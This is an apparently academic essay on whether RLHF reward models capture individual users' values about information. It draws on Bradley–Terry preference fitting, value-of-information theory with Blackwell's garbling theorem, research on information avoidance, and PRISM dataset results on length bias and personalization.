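# Whether reward models that score information capture a user's own values

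## Information goods, reward models and the question at issue

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that learns from human judgements to give text numerical scores. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores in place of human raters because no team of people could read every answer a system produces during training. Much of that text is information, such as explanations, reports, summaries and advice. The value of information depends on who receives it, so it is an open question how far one learned score can reflect an answer's value to the person who asked.

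Suppose two people ask an assistant, in the same words, how an mRNA vaccine works. One is an immunologist preparing a lecture. The other has a vaccination appointment tomorrow and last studied biology at fifteen. The assistant has two candidate answers. The plain one is four sentences long: the vaccine carries instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, the body's cells briefly make that piece, the immune system learns to recognise it, and a sore arm or a day of tiredness is normal. The technical one covers the lipid particles that carry the mRNA into cells, the chemical changes that keep cells from reacting to the mRNA as an infection, and how helper T cells prompt B cells to make better antibodies.

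Both answers are correct. The immunologist would rank the technical answer higher, since the plain one tells her nothing new. The beginner would rank the plain answer higher, because he mostly wants to know what to expect tomorrow and the technical answer leaves that out. A scorer that receives only the question and the two answers will rank them wrongly for one of these people, or for both if it scores them equally.

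### Why the quality of information is hard to judge

An information good is anything whose value to its receiver lies in what they learn from it, such as an answer, an explanation or a report. Economists often define the term more broadly. *Information markets and nonmarkets*, a survey by Bergemann and Ottaviani, adopts Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's definition, which covers anything that can be encoded as a stream of bits, including films and music. The survey lists three features that economists have recognised since at least Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962: information is hard to evaluate, costs almost nothing to copy, and is difficult to keep from people who have not paid. The difficulty of evaluation is the feature that matters for scoring information, while the other two determine who earns money from it.

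Information is often harder to evaluate than a chair, which a buyer can test by sitting on it. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, and that ignorance limits how well they can check the response they get. Using the information does not always reveal its quality either. Bergemann and Ottaviani remark that the quality of a new idea can stay unclear long after someone has applied it.

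Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, noticed that buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. He suggested that a buyer might rely on the average value of that class of information, as shown by past experience. But if an item is worth different amounts to different people, he argued, buyers who do this will buy the wrong information and it will go to the wrong people. A learned score is somewhat similar, since it uses past judgements to estimate how people in general will receive a given kind of answer.

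Some aspects of quality are easier to see than others, though. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies to Arrow that buyers can know beforehand whether information is relevant to their problem, but are uncertain whether the seller was able to acquire the knowledge and will disclose it reliably. If the same is true of assistants, the beginner can see that the plain answer speaks to his worry, but not whether it is true. People would then be better at judging an answer's fit, which varies from reader to reader, than its accuracy, which is the same for everyone. They can still misjudge fit, because they may not realise that some fact matters to them.

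### How human comparisons become a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. Developers collect people's comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train a language model to produce responses that score well. The language model being trained is called the policy.

Reward models are trained on preference data. A person reads a prompt and two responses, often side by side, and marks which is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main reason for asking people to compare responses is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and some ask for a ranking of several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raters ranked between four and nine responses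 to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Whatever the interface, developers commonly record only which response in each pair was chosen and which was rejected. "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

The person who rates an answer is often not the person who wanted the information. Professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular models, according to Lambert, and it is still an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses. One reason to separate the roles is that raters may reward sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter users and agree with them, when they are the ones being flattered. The drawback for information goods is that a rater who compares the two vaccine answers for a stranger has to guess who the stranger is.

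To fit the scorer, developers typically take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into one number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, links these numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

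The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the technical answer scores 2.1 and the plain one 1.3, the difference is 0.8. $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 raters in 100 would choose the technical answer. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert defines the penalty for each comparison as the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.37 if the rater picked the technical answer and 1.17 if the rater picked the plain one. When a rater picks the plain answer, training moves the two scores closer together, and if enough raters do the same, it reverses their order.

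The gap between two scores therefore measures how predictable a choice is, not how much depends on it. If six raters in ten slightly prefer one answer and the other four badly need the alternative, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4 in favour of the majority's answer, the same as if the minority hardly cared. To account for strength of preference, Meta added a margin to the formula for its language model Llama 2, so that the scores had to lie further apart when a rater found one response much better. It dropped the margin for Llama 3, having found that the improvements from it diminished after scaling.

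Developers can use the scorer in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes, say, sixteen answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training on the scores makes the policy more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. In both cases, $r(x, y)$ is a measurable proxy for what developers care about.

### Four kinds of scorer

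The model just described is a scalar reward model, which maps a prompt and a response directly to a number. A generative reward model first writes text, such as a critique or a list of criteria, and then gives its verdict. An LLM judge is a language model that is instructed to compare or grade responses but has no special training for the task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts it as the most common kind of generative reward model. Rubric-based scoring splits overall quality into explicit criteria and checks each one, although many such systems then combine the results into a single number (*Open Rubric System*, 2026).

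Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, divide a sound evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the responses compare on each criterion, and how to combine the comparisons into a preference. A user's values could enter mainly through the first and third. The immunologist and the beginner could agree on nearly all of the comparisons, since both can see that the technical answer has more depth and that the plain one uses fewer specialist terms. They disagree about which of these properties should count, and how heavily. A scalar reward model makes all three decisions at once and shows none of them, whereas a rubric at least states the criteria, so someone could ask whose they are.

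The values behind these scores usually belong to nobody in particular. Rubric generators tend to work from a single "universal evaluator" prompt, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which proposes using several roles instead. Under the best-known instructions for an LLM judge, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge is to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to be as objective as possible. The instructions include the user's question but nothing about the user.

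### A score with no place for the user

The notation has the same gap, since the function $r(x, y)$ takes a prompt and a response but has no argument for the person asking. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark for scorers, note that standard reward models learn from question-answer pairs and are not trained to use a user's history. If the immunologist and the beginner both rate the vaccine answers, the data will contain the same prompt and the same pair of answers with opposite labels. With equal numbers of each kind of rater, the best fit scores the two answers equally and gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even though anyone who knew who was choosing could have predicted every choice.

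Users can partly get around this by describing themselves. "I'm an immunologist; how does an mRNA vaccine work?" is a different $x$, and a good scorer may rank the answers differently for it. But people leave out most of what matters, often because they don't know it matters, and the scorer can only fill the gap with what its raters tended to like. The obvious fix is to add a separate input for the user, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does by including the assistant's stored memories of that person. This still doesn't settle what the new score should predict.

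### Rated, stated and endorsed

Lambert observes that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on RLHF do not always separate the two. The question of whether a score captures a user's own values about information can be read in at least three ways.

A person's *rated preference* is what they favor when they choose between or rate actual responses. If the beginner keeps picking short, reassuring answers, his rated preference is for such answers, whatever he might say about himself. Of the three, only rated preference enters the standard fitting procedure, and the preference used there is commonly another person's.

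A *stated preference* is what someone says matters to them in a survey, a profile or an instruction. It can differ from a rated preference even when the person is honest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a user who once requested explanations tailored to their profession and now wants a general overview of a topic. An assistant that applies the old request would follow the user's own words but could narrow the answer in a way the new question doesn't call for.

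An *endorsed value* is one a person would stand by after reflection, knowing the consequences and the relevant facts. Information economics has a similar idea. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) argue that when a seller knows more than a buyer, prices reflect only the buyer's "superficial preferences", which are based on what she already knows, and miss what she would prefer with full information. They see the same problem in RLHF. A rater reads the answer before scoring it, which a buyer of information often cannot do, but reading an answer does not reveal what it omits. Suppose the plain vaccine answer leaves out a warning for people with certain severe allergies, and the beginner has one of them. He would rate the answer highly today but withdraw the rating once he learned of the omission.

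Such gaps can come from conflicting preferences as well as missing facts. Lambert mentions economists who hold that people have preferences about their own preferences, which makes preferences harder to measure. For example, someone may reliably choose the answer that agrees with him but wish he didn't.

There is a good case for treating endorsed values as the real target and ratings as a poor substitute. But an endorsed value can't be observed directly, unlike a rating, which records something the user did. Whoever estimates an endorsed value has to decide which facts are relevant and how much reflection is enough, and those decisions can easily substitute the estimator's values for the user's.

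### The rival hypothesis

A simpler account is that reward models may learn from judgements of information a generic idea of an informative answer, one that is accurate, detailed, well organised and on topic. The score would then reflect the qualities shared by answers that people call informative, and would have little connection to what any one person needed to find out.

Informativeness is how much a message changes beliefs, or how much content it carries, regardless of anyone's goals. The value of information is how much better off a person is, by their own utilities, when they decide with it rather than without it. The technical vaccine answer has more content than the alternative for every reader, but it is more valuable to the immunologist and less valuable to the beginner.

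The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they agree about many cases. Almost everyone prefers a true answer to a false one and a relevant answer to an irrelevant one, so a purely generic score would match most people's choices when one response is plainly worse. Both accounts therefore predict high pairwise accuracy on such pairs, meaning that the scorer usually ranks the preferred response higher. Better tests of the two accounts are pairs of sound answers that different people rank in opposite orders, and pairs that one person ranks differently before and after learning how the advice turned out.

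## What a piece of information is worth to one person

Ana and Ben are each planning an outdoor event, and each puts the chance of rain at 0.1. A dry event is worth +10 to either of them, and a cancelled one is worth 0. A wet event is worth −20 to Ana but only −5 to Ben, who has a barn nearby. Both then read a forecast and raise their estimates of the chance of rain to 0.4.

Before the forecast, Ana expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 from going ahead and Ben expected 8.5, so neither would have cancelled. After the forecast, Ana expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she cancels. Ben expects 4, so he still goes ahead. The forecast is worth 2 to Ana, because cancelling gives her 0 instead of an expected −2. It is worth nothing to Ben, because he would have gone ahead without it.

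Yet the forecast changes Ana's and Ben's beliefs by the same amount. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how much a message changes someone's probabilities, is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31 nats, for both of them. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) A score based only on relative entropy would therefore be the same for both.

### The value of a message, before and after reading

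Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, worked out the theory behind this calculation in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication outside its own field. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so if you are as likely to lose all your money on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a theory that ignores consequences cannot describe how much uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

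For a single message $m$, the value is

$$V(m) = \max_a E[U(a) \mid m] - E[U(a_0) \mid m]$$

where $U(a)$ is the person's utility from taking action $a$, and $a_0$ is the action she would have taken without the message. The first term is what she expects from her best action now that she has read $m$. The second is what she now expects from her old plan. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who give a version of this formula, also subtract the price of the information.

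Both terms use the beliefs she holds after reading. Tomasik (2007) warns in *Expected value of information* that it can mislead to compare how well off she expected to be before the message with how well off she expects to be after it. Ana's expectations fell from 7 to 0 because of the weather, and the forecast let her avoid some of the damage, but that comparison would count the forecast as 7 units of harm. $V(m)$ can never be negative before costs, since she can always keep her old plan.

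A source's value *before* reading is the average of $V(m)$ over the messages it might send. Suppose the forecaster issues this warning on 25 days in 100 and correctly rules out rain on the other 75. (This fits the starting belief, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.) Ana gains 2 on a quarter of days and nothing on the rest, so the service is worth 0.5 a day to her. She should pay no more than that to subscribe, even though a warning is worth 2 once she has read it. Arrow's buyer has to decide using the value before reading, while Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh model a rater's score as the value after reading.

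One can also judge the warning by what happens afterward. If Ana cancels because of it, the day will still turn out dry six times in ten, and she will lose 10. The other four times she will save 20. Following the warning gains her 2 on average, but most of the time it leaves her worse off. Howard found the same pattern in a 1967 follow-up paper, where a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs. Learning the costs in advance raises the company's expected profit, but it makes no difference to the actual profit with probability 19/32, lowers it with probability 7/32, and raises it with probability only 6/32. People who judge advice by its outcome will therefore often rate good advice poorly.

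The bidding problem also shows that the amount of uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of removing it. The company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Without more information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the exact cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, and learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The range of rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the lowest rival bid can control whether it wins the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only stops it from bidding too low.

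Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. Two facts can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, as when a second forecaster repeats the first. So adding up points for each fact will not in general give the value of an answer, even if the points for each fact are right.

### When one source is better for everyone

Some sources of information are at least as good as others for everybody, even though the value of a source can vary from person to person. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell identifies these sources.

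Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared two relations between sources of information. Under the first, which he took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, source A is more informative than source B if a person can achieve with A anything she could achieve with B, whatever actions are available and whatever losses they carry. The second holds if B is a *garbling* of A, meaning that someone who sees only A's message could produce a convincing imitation of B's by adding noise or dropping detail, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell showed that the second relation implies the first, and that the two are equivalent when the truth has only two possible states, such as rain and no rain. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to all sources with finitely many possible messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that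 restriction.

If B is a garbling of A, then a person who has A can garble it herself and do whatever she would have done with B, so A cannot leave her worse off. Conversely, if B is not a garbling of A, then some possible decision-maker, with some set of stakes, would do better with B than with A.

Three forecasting services show both cases. Over 100 days, 10 of them wet, the perfect service warns on exactly the 10 wet days. The cautious service, described above, warns on 25 days, including all 10 wet ones. The reticent service warns only when it is certain, on 2 of the wet days. When it gives no warning, the chance of rain is still about 8%, and both Ana and Ben go ahead.

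| Service | Value to Ana, per day | Value to Ben, per day | Average change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 nats |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 nats |
| Reticent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 nats |

The other two services are garblings of the perfect one. The cautious service adds false alarms on 15 dry days, and the reticent service suppresses 8 of the 10 warnings. So nobody could do better with either of them than with the perfect service, whatever their stakes. Ana does better with the cautious service than with the reticent one, but Ben does better with the reticent one, because he cancels only if the chance of rain exceeds two thirds and a warning from the cautious service never raises it that high. Since Ana and Ben rank the two services differently, the theorem implies that neither is a garbling of the other. Relative entropy scores the cautious service more than three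 times as high as the reticent one, which is the wrong order for Ben.

Measures of informativeness have some connection with decisions. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure valid if it equals the value of news in at least one decision problem, and they characterise all the valid measures. Relative entropy is one. Suppose a forecaster must announce a probability of rain, and her utility is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what then happened. If a message moves her from 0.1 to 0.4, the formula for $V(m)$ gives the same 0.31 nats calculated above. So relative entropy is the value of information to a person with those particular stakes, and using it as a general score treats everyone as if they shared them.

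When one source is a garbled version of another, the choice of uncertainty measure does no harm. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the original source reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as the garbled one on every concave measure, a broad class that includes Shannon's entropy. At worst, a measure rates the two as equal. For other pairs, any single ranking by informativeness will be wrong for some possible reader.

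A summary written only from a report is a garbling of that report. Two answers from an assistant are usually not related in this way, because each tends to contain something the other lacks. The plain vaccine answer mentions the sore arm, and the technical one describes the lipid particles. A reader of one could not reconstruct the other, so Blackwell's theorem gives no reason to expect the immunologist and the beginner to agree on which answer is worth more.

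### Reading costs and what the reader already knows

Even where one source is a garbling of another, the ranking assumes that using information takes no time or effort. Suppose the perfect forecast comes as a long technical bulletin, and Ana values the time and effort of working through it each day at 1.6. Her net gain is then 0.4, so she is better off with the cautious service, which takes a second to read and is worth 0.5. The bulletin is worth at most 0.5 to Ben, so he should skip it unless he is a meteorologist who can read it at a glance.

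Blackwell's decision-makers also extract everything that a message implies. A result in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes this assumption look very strong. The paper proves that an explanation computed from a model's prediction and the data behind it cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has both, because the explanation is a garbling of what she has. Such an explanation can help only readers who fall short of this ideal. The same goes for summaries and worked examples. A patient may decide better after one page of advice than after the forty-page guideline it came from, although the guideline is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense.

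The value of a message also depends on what it adds to the information the reader is already using. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define this added value as the best expected payoff from the new signal and the person's existing decisions together, minus the best expected payoff from those decisions alone. In their example, a person who leaves the umbrella at home on a wet day loses 100, and one who carries it on a dry day loses 50. If her decisions about the umbrella already follow the clouds closely, a report on cloud cover adds little, even though cloud cover predicts rain. They estimate what people know from their decisions, reasoning that information someone uses should eventually show up as variation in what they do. A small added value can mean either that the message is irrelevant or that the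 person has already made use of it, and someone who looks only at the message cannot tell which.

Prior knowledge can even reverse a Blackwell ranking. Suppose Ana owns a barometer that shows the right weather on a random half of days and the opposite on the rest, so it is useless on its own. She can receive either the cautious forecast or a daily note saying whether the barometer is reading correctly. For anyone without the barometer, the note carries no information about the weather, so the forecast is better for every decision about rain. For Ana, the note turns the barometer into a perfect forecast, worth 2 a day, while the cautious forecast is still worth 0.5.

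*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) identifies when one source is better than another whatever a person's preferences and whatever other sources she has. Under its "reveal-or-refine" condition, every message from the better source must either reveal the truth completely or include everything the other source would have said. *Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) extends this to information that arrives over time. Its example is a reader who chooses between a year of the *Financial Times* and a year of the *Wall Street Journal*, and who also hears from others, such as relatives, friends and cable television. One newspaper is sure to be better for her, whatever her preferences and other sources, only if the condition holds in every period. Two real newspapers would hardly ever meet it, and I doubt that two independently written answers would meet it much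 more often.

### Information that serves no decision

So far, this section has assumed that information has value only if it could change what someone does. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes this as the standard view in economics and reviews a large body of evidence against it. The paper counts someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would turn it down even if it were free. Some people will even pay to avoid information. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, participants could be tested for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. The standard view predicts that nobody would pay to avoid a result, and it doesn't explain why more people did so for the more serious virus.

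People also seek out information they can't use. Eliaz and Schotter gave participants a choice in which the same option was best whatever the facts were, and found that they were still willing to pay to learn the facts. After the market has risen, investors check their accounts more often on weekends, even though the market is closed and a second look shows them nothing new.

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, try to bring these motives together. They suggest that people estimate the value of information by combining its expected effects on their actions, their feelings and their understanding of the world. People seem to weight these effects differently. Neuroscience News' *Whether People Inform Themselves or Remain Ignorant Is Due to Three Factors* reports a later study by Sharot's group in which most people fell into one of three types. Some mostly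 consider how the information will make them feel, some mostly consider its usefulness, and others mostly want to know about things they often think about.

It is hard to make this estimate for someone else. *Would You Want to Know?*, by Sharot and Sunstein, gives an example from Sunstein's family. Doctors found that his father had a fatal brain tumour and probably eighteen months to live, but his mother told his father that he only had headaches. In the paper's reconstruction, she judged that the truth would make him miserable, that he could do nothing about the disease, and that knowing would not help him much in understanding his life. Each of these judgements is open to question. A man with eighteen months left might want to change his will or visit old friends, and he might have wanted the truth even if it made him unhappy. She may have been right about him, but he never had the chance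 to say whether he wanted to know.

The formula can accommodate feelings if utility depends on beliefs as well as on events. Write $p$ for the person's beliefs before the message, $q$ for her beliefs after it, and $h$ for how good it feels to hold a given set of beliefs. The value after reading becomes

$$V(m) + h(q) - h(p)$$

Suppose worry lowers Ben's utility by 5 times the chance he gives to rain. The warning raises that chance by 0.3 without changing what he does, so it is now worth −1.5 to him. More information can therefore leave a person worse off, so Blackwell's guarantee no longer holds.

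Before reading, though, Ben has no reason to avoid this forecast. He loses 1.5 on each of the 25 days with a warning and gains 0.5 on each of the 75 days with an all-clear, which averages to zero. This happens whenever worry is proportional to probability, because a person with consistent beliefs cannot expect a message to move them in a particular direction. One way to explain avoidance is to assume also that bad news hurts more than equally good news pleases, but Golman and colleagues object that this predicts much more avoidance than researchers observe. *The demand for and avoidance of information* assumes instead that news draws attention to its subject, so people seek information on questions they like thinking about and avoid it on the rest.

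With $h$ added, the formula predicts little until someone measures $h$ for the person in question, because almost any choice to seek or avoid information fits some version of it. The extended formula also gives comfort a value whether or not the comforting message is true. A score that counted only the father's mood would have ranked the headaches above the tumour. Golman and colleagues argue that the pleasure and pain people get from their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that people would want an assistant to sacrifice accuracy to make them feel better.

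### Understanding for its own sake

The desire to understand is harder to classify, because much of it may be a desire for knowledge that could be useful later. When a doctor offered Sharot genetic sequencing during a pregnancy, she accepted at once, without knowing what she would do with the results. She and Sunstein note that this fits the classic theory, in which knowledge is valuable because it might prove useful. The formula can cover such cases by averaging over the decisions a person might one day face. The beginner who learns how vaccines work may never need more than he does for tomorrow's appointment, or he may use the knowledge in the next epidemic.

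The better test is whether people want information that could not help with any decision. Eliaz and Schotter's experiment, in which participants paid for such information, comes close. Golman and colleagues take such findings as a possible sign of inherent curiosity. But participants may simply have wanted to feel sure that they had chosen well, which is closer to wanting comfort than to wanting understanding. Some people probably do value understanding for itself, but this evidence doesn't show how many do or how much they value it.

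If the person values having accurate beliefs, the formula needs little change. It can treat stating a belief as an action and reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a payoff under which people do best by reporting what they think. The forecaster with logarithmic utility was an example. Guo, Ustun and Hullman show that any decision problem has an equivalent in which the action is stating a belief and the payoff is a proper scoring rule.

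But people often come to understand something without learning any new facts. The beginner may know that the vaccine carries instructions for only one piece of the virus, and that one piece cannot cause the disease, and still worry about catching the disease until someone connects the two facts for him. An ideal reader would already have drawn the conclusion, so the explanation would be worth nothing to that reader. Measuring its value to the beginner requires either modeling what he fails to work out for himself or asking him how much he cares about understanding it.

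## What people's ratings of answers record

Developers rely on ratings because nobody could use the methods above to work out the value of every answer to every reader. A rating may reflect what the rater values, but it may also reflect the answer's length, the rater's mood or their guess about what the researchers want.

### People rating answers to their own questions

Most preference data cannot separate these influences, because raters judge answers to strangers' questions and nobody asks them what they care about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, a public dataset that avoids both problems. In late 2023, 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and about how an AI model should behave. They used sliders to rate how important it was to them that a model be factual and informative, well written, safe,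 creative and so on.

Most participants then talked to the models. They were asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the system recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards the participant rated the best opening answer on the qualities from the survey, and rated how much each quality had influenced the choice.

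PRISM contains stated preferences, rated preferences and reasons from the same people. The raters had asked the questions themselves and had no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. They suggested several explanations. Someone who cares about safety might never have had a conversation in which it came up, or might have found none of the answers safe. Others may not have known in the abstract what would matter to them, or may have told the researchers what they thought they should say.

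People also disagreed about which model they rated highest. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if ratings were random.

### Longer answers get higher ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to find out which features of an answer go with a high rating, and whether people's stated priorities predict which features they reward. They analysed 29,347 ratings of opening answers by 1,396 participants, and compared only answers that the same person had received to the same message. A generous rater or an easy question therefore could not distort the comparison. In simplified form, their model of a rating $s$ is

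$$s = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \text{model} + \text{position} + \text{error}$$

Here $\alpha$ is whatever all the answers in one conversation share, $x_k$ is how much of feature $k$ an answer has, and $\beta_k$ is the weight raters give that feature. The other terms account for which model wrote the answer, where it appeared on the screen, and chance.

A computer measured twelve features from the text. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey, and five were properties the survey had not mentioned, including length. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than competing answers received 5.56 more points. Similarity in meaning to the question added 3.69 points and lists or headings added 1.93, while refusal language ("as an AI, I cannot...") lowered the score by 2.14. Phrases that urge caution made almost no difference.

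This doesn't prove that padding an answer would raise its rating. The typical answer in PRISM had only 57 words, and at that size a longer answer will often tell the reader more. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. But nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the study cannot show whether participants preferred more information or mistook length for information.

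The study measured "informational density" by counting numbers and capitalised words per hundred words. The standardised association between this measure and perceived factuality was only 0.01, compared with 0.09 for length. But the measure is crude. The plain vaccine answer from the opening example contains almost no numbers or names, yet it tells the beginner what will happen tomorrow. Dividing by the number of words also removes any credit for saying more. The result shows that counting numbers and names is a poor way to predict what readers find informative, but it doesn't show that readers are indifferent to information.

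### Stated priorities and what people reward

If people rate answers according to their stated priorities, those who care more about a quality should give it more weight. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing $\beta_k$ with $\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k$, where $S_k$ is how important a participant considers quality $k$ relative to the other six. If the prediction is right, $\gamma_k$ should be positive. Averaged over the seven text measures, $\gamma$ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero.

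They then replaced the text measures with each model's reputation, which is how well other participants thought its answers did on each quality. The average rose to 0.93, clearly above zero. For instance, people who especially wanted to hear several viewpoints did not give noticeably more credit for phrases such as "on the other hand", but they did favour models that others thought were good at presenting several viewpoints.

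The match between priorities and ratings was fairly specific to each quality, though still small compared with the effect of length. A model that people rated highly on one quality usually did well on the rest, so reputation might have measured only which models were good overall. But when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the average fell to −0.06.

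At least three things could explain the gap between 0.09 and 0.93. The first is that people don't know what drives their own judgements. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered. In PRISM, the reasons people gave were closely related to how well they thought the answer did on the quality in question, but barely related to measured differences in the text. People may have reported their impressions accurately without knowing what in the text caused them. But they gave their reasons and impressions at the same time and in similar words, which would make the two agree more closely anyway.

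Poor measurement could also explain the gap, and it seems the better explanation for the 0.09. If a text measure barely tracks the quality it stands for, someone who cares about that quality has no reason to prefer texts that score high on the measure. The reputations came from human impressions, so they had a better chance of capturing what the survey asked about. But they were also averages over many people, which removes noise and could account for part of their advantage.

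The third possible explanation is that what people want depends on what they are asking. The weight on length rose when the opening message was longer and when the topic was controversial. Someone might want a two-line answer about boiling eggs and a full page about a custody dispute, and a survey they answer once in advance cannot record both preferences. These explanations are compatible, and the study was not designed to measure how much of the gap each accounts for.

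People's written requests were more informative about the weight they gave length. Participants wrote feedback after each conversation, and the researchers used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation of the request score. This held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length. The rules missed about four in five of the requests that a human coder found, so the true relationship could well be stronger.

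A request for a shorter answer is a stated preference about a specific answer, whereas "accuracy matters" is a general one. Nearly everyone agrees with the general statements. When people were surveyed, they rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Such a survey would hardly distinguish the immunologist from the beginner, but a complaint about too much jargon would.

### How much it helps to know the person

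A developer might not care why people prefer an answer, as long as the score predicts which one they will prefer. Chen and colleagues trained a model on pooled data from many participants and used it to predict which of two answers other people would rank higher. It was right for 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then added different kinds of information about the person ranking the answers.

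| Change to the pooled model | Change in pairwise accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add requests from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past ratings of each AI model | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to the models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to the text measures | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

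A gain of 0.13 points is about one extra correct prediction in every 770 pairs. Switching to a better pooled model gained more than eight times as much. PRISM-X, a follow-up that brought back 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from training on a person's own ratings.

The same study found lasting differences in what people want from an answer, especially in how long it should be. In units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal, and a pooled score would wrongly favor longer ones for them.

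A typical participant held only six conversations. The weight a person put on length varied about as much between their conversations as the average weight varied between people. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Simulations showed that they would be almost unrelated even if the lasting differences between people were real. Personal weights improved predictions of the score a person would give an answer, but not of which answer the person would rank higher, the prediction that matters most for a reward model.

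### Short answers from the models of 2023

PRISM's models include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are far less capable than today's assistants. The researchers told the models to answer in about 50 words and set a hard limit that cut some answers off. About 13% of the answers that Chen and colleagues analysed stop mid-sentence.

Both facts restrict what one can conclude about length. Under such a tight limit, it is unsurprising that the rules found requests for more detail from 24% of participants and for brevity from only 7%. A preference for 90 words over 50 doesn't imply a preference for 900 over 500, both of which a modern assistant can easily write.

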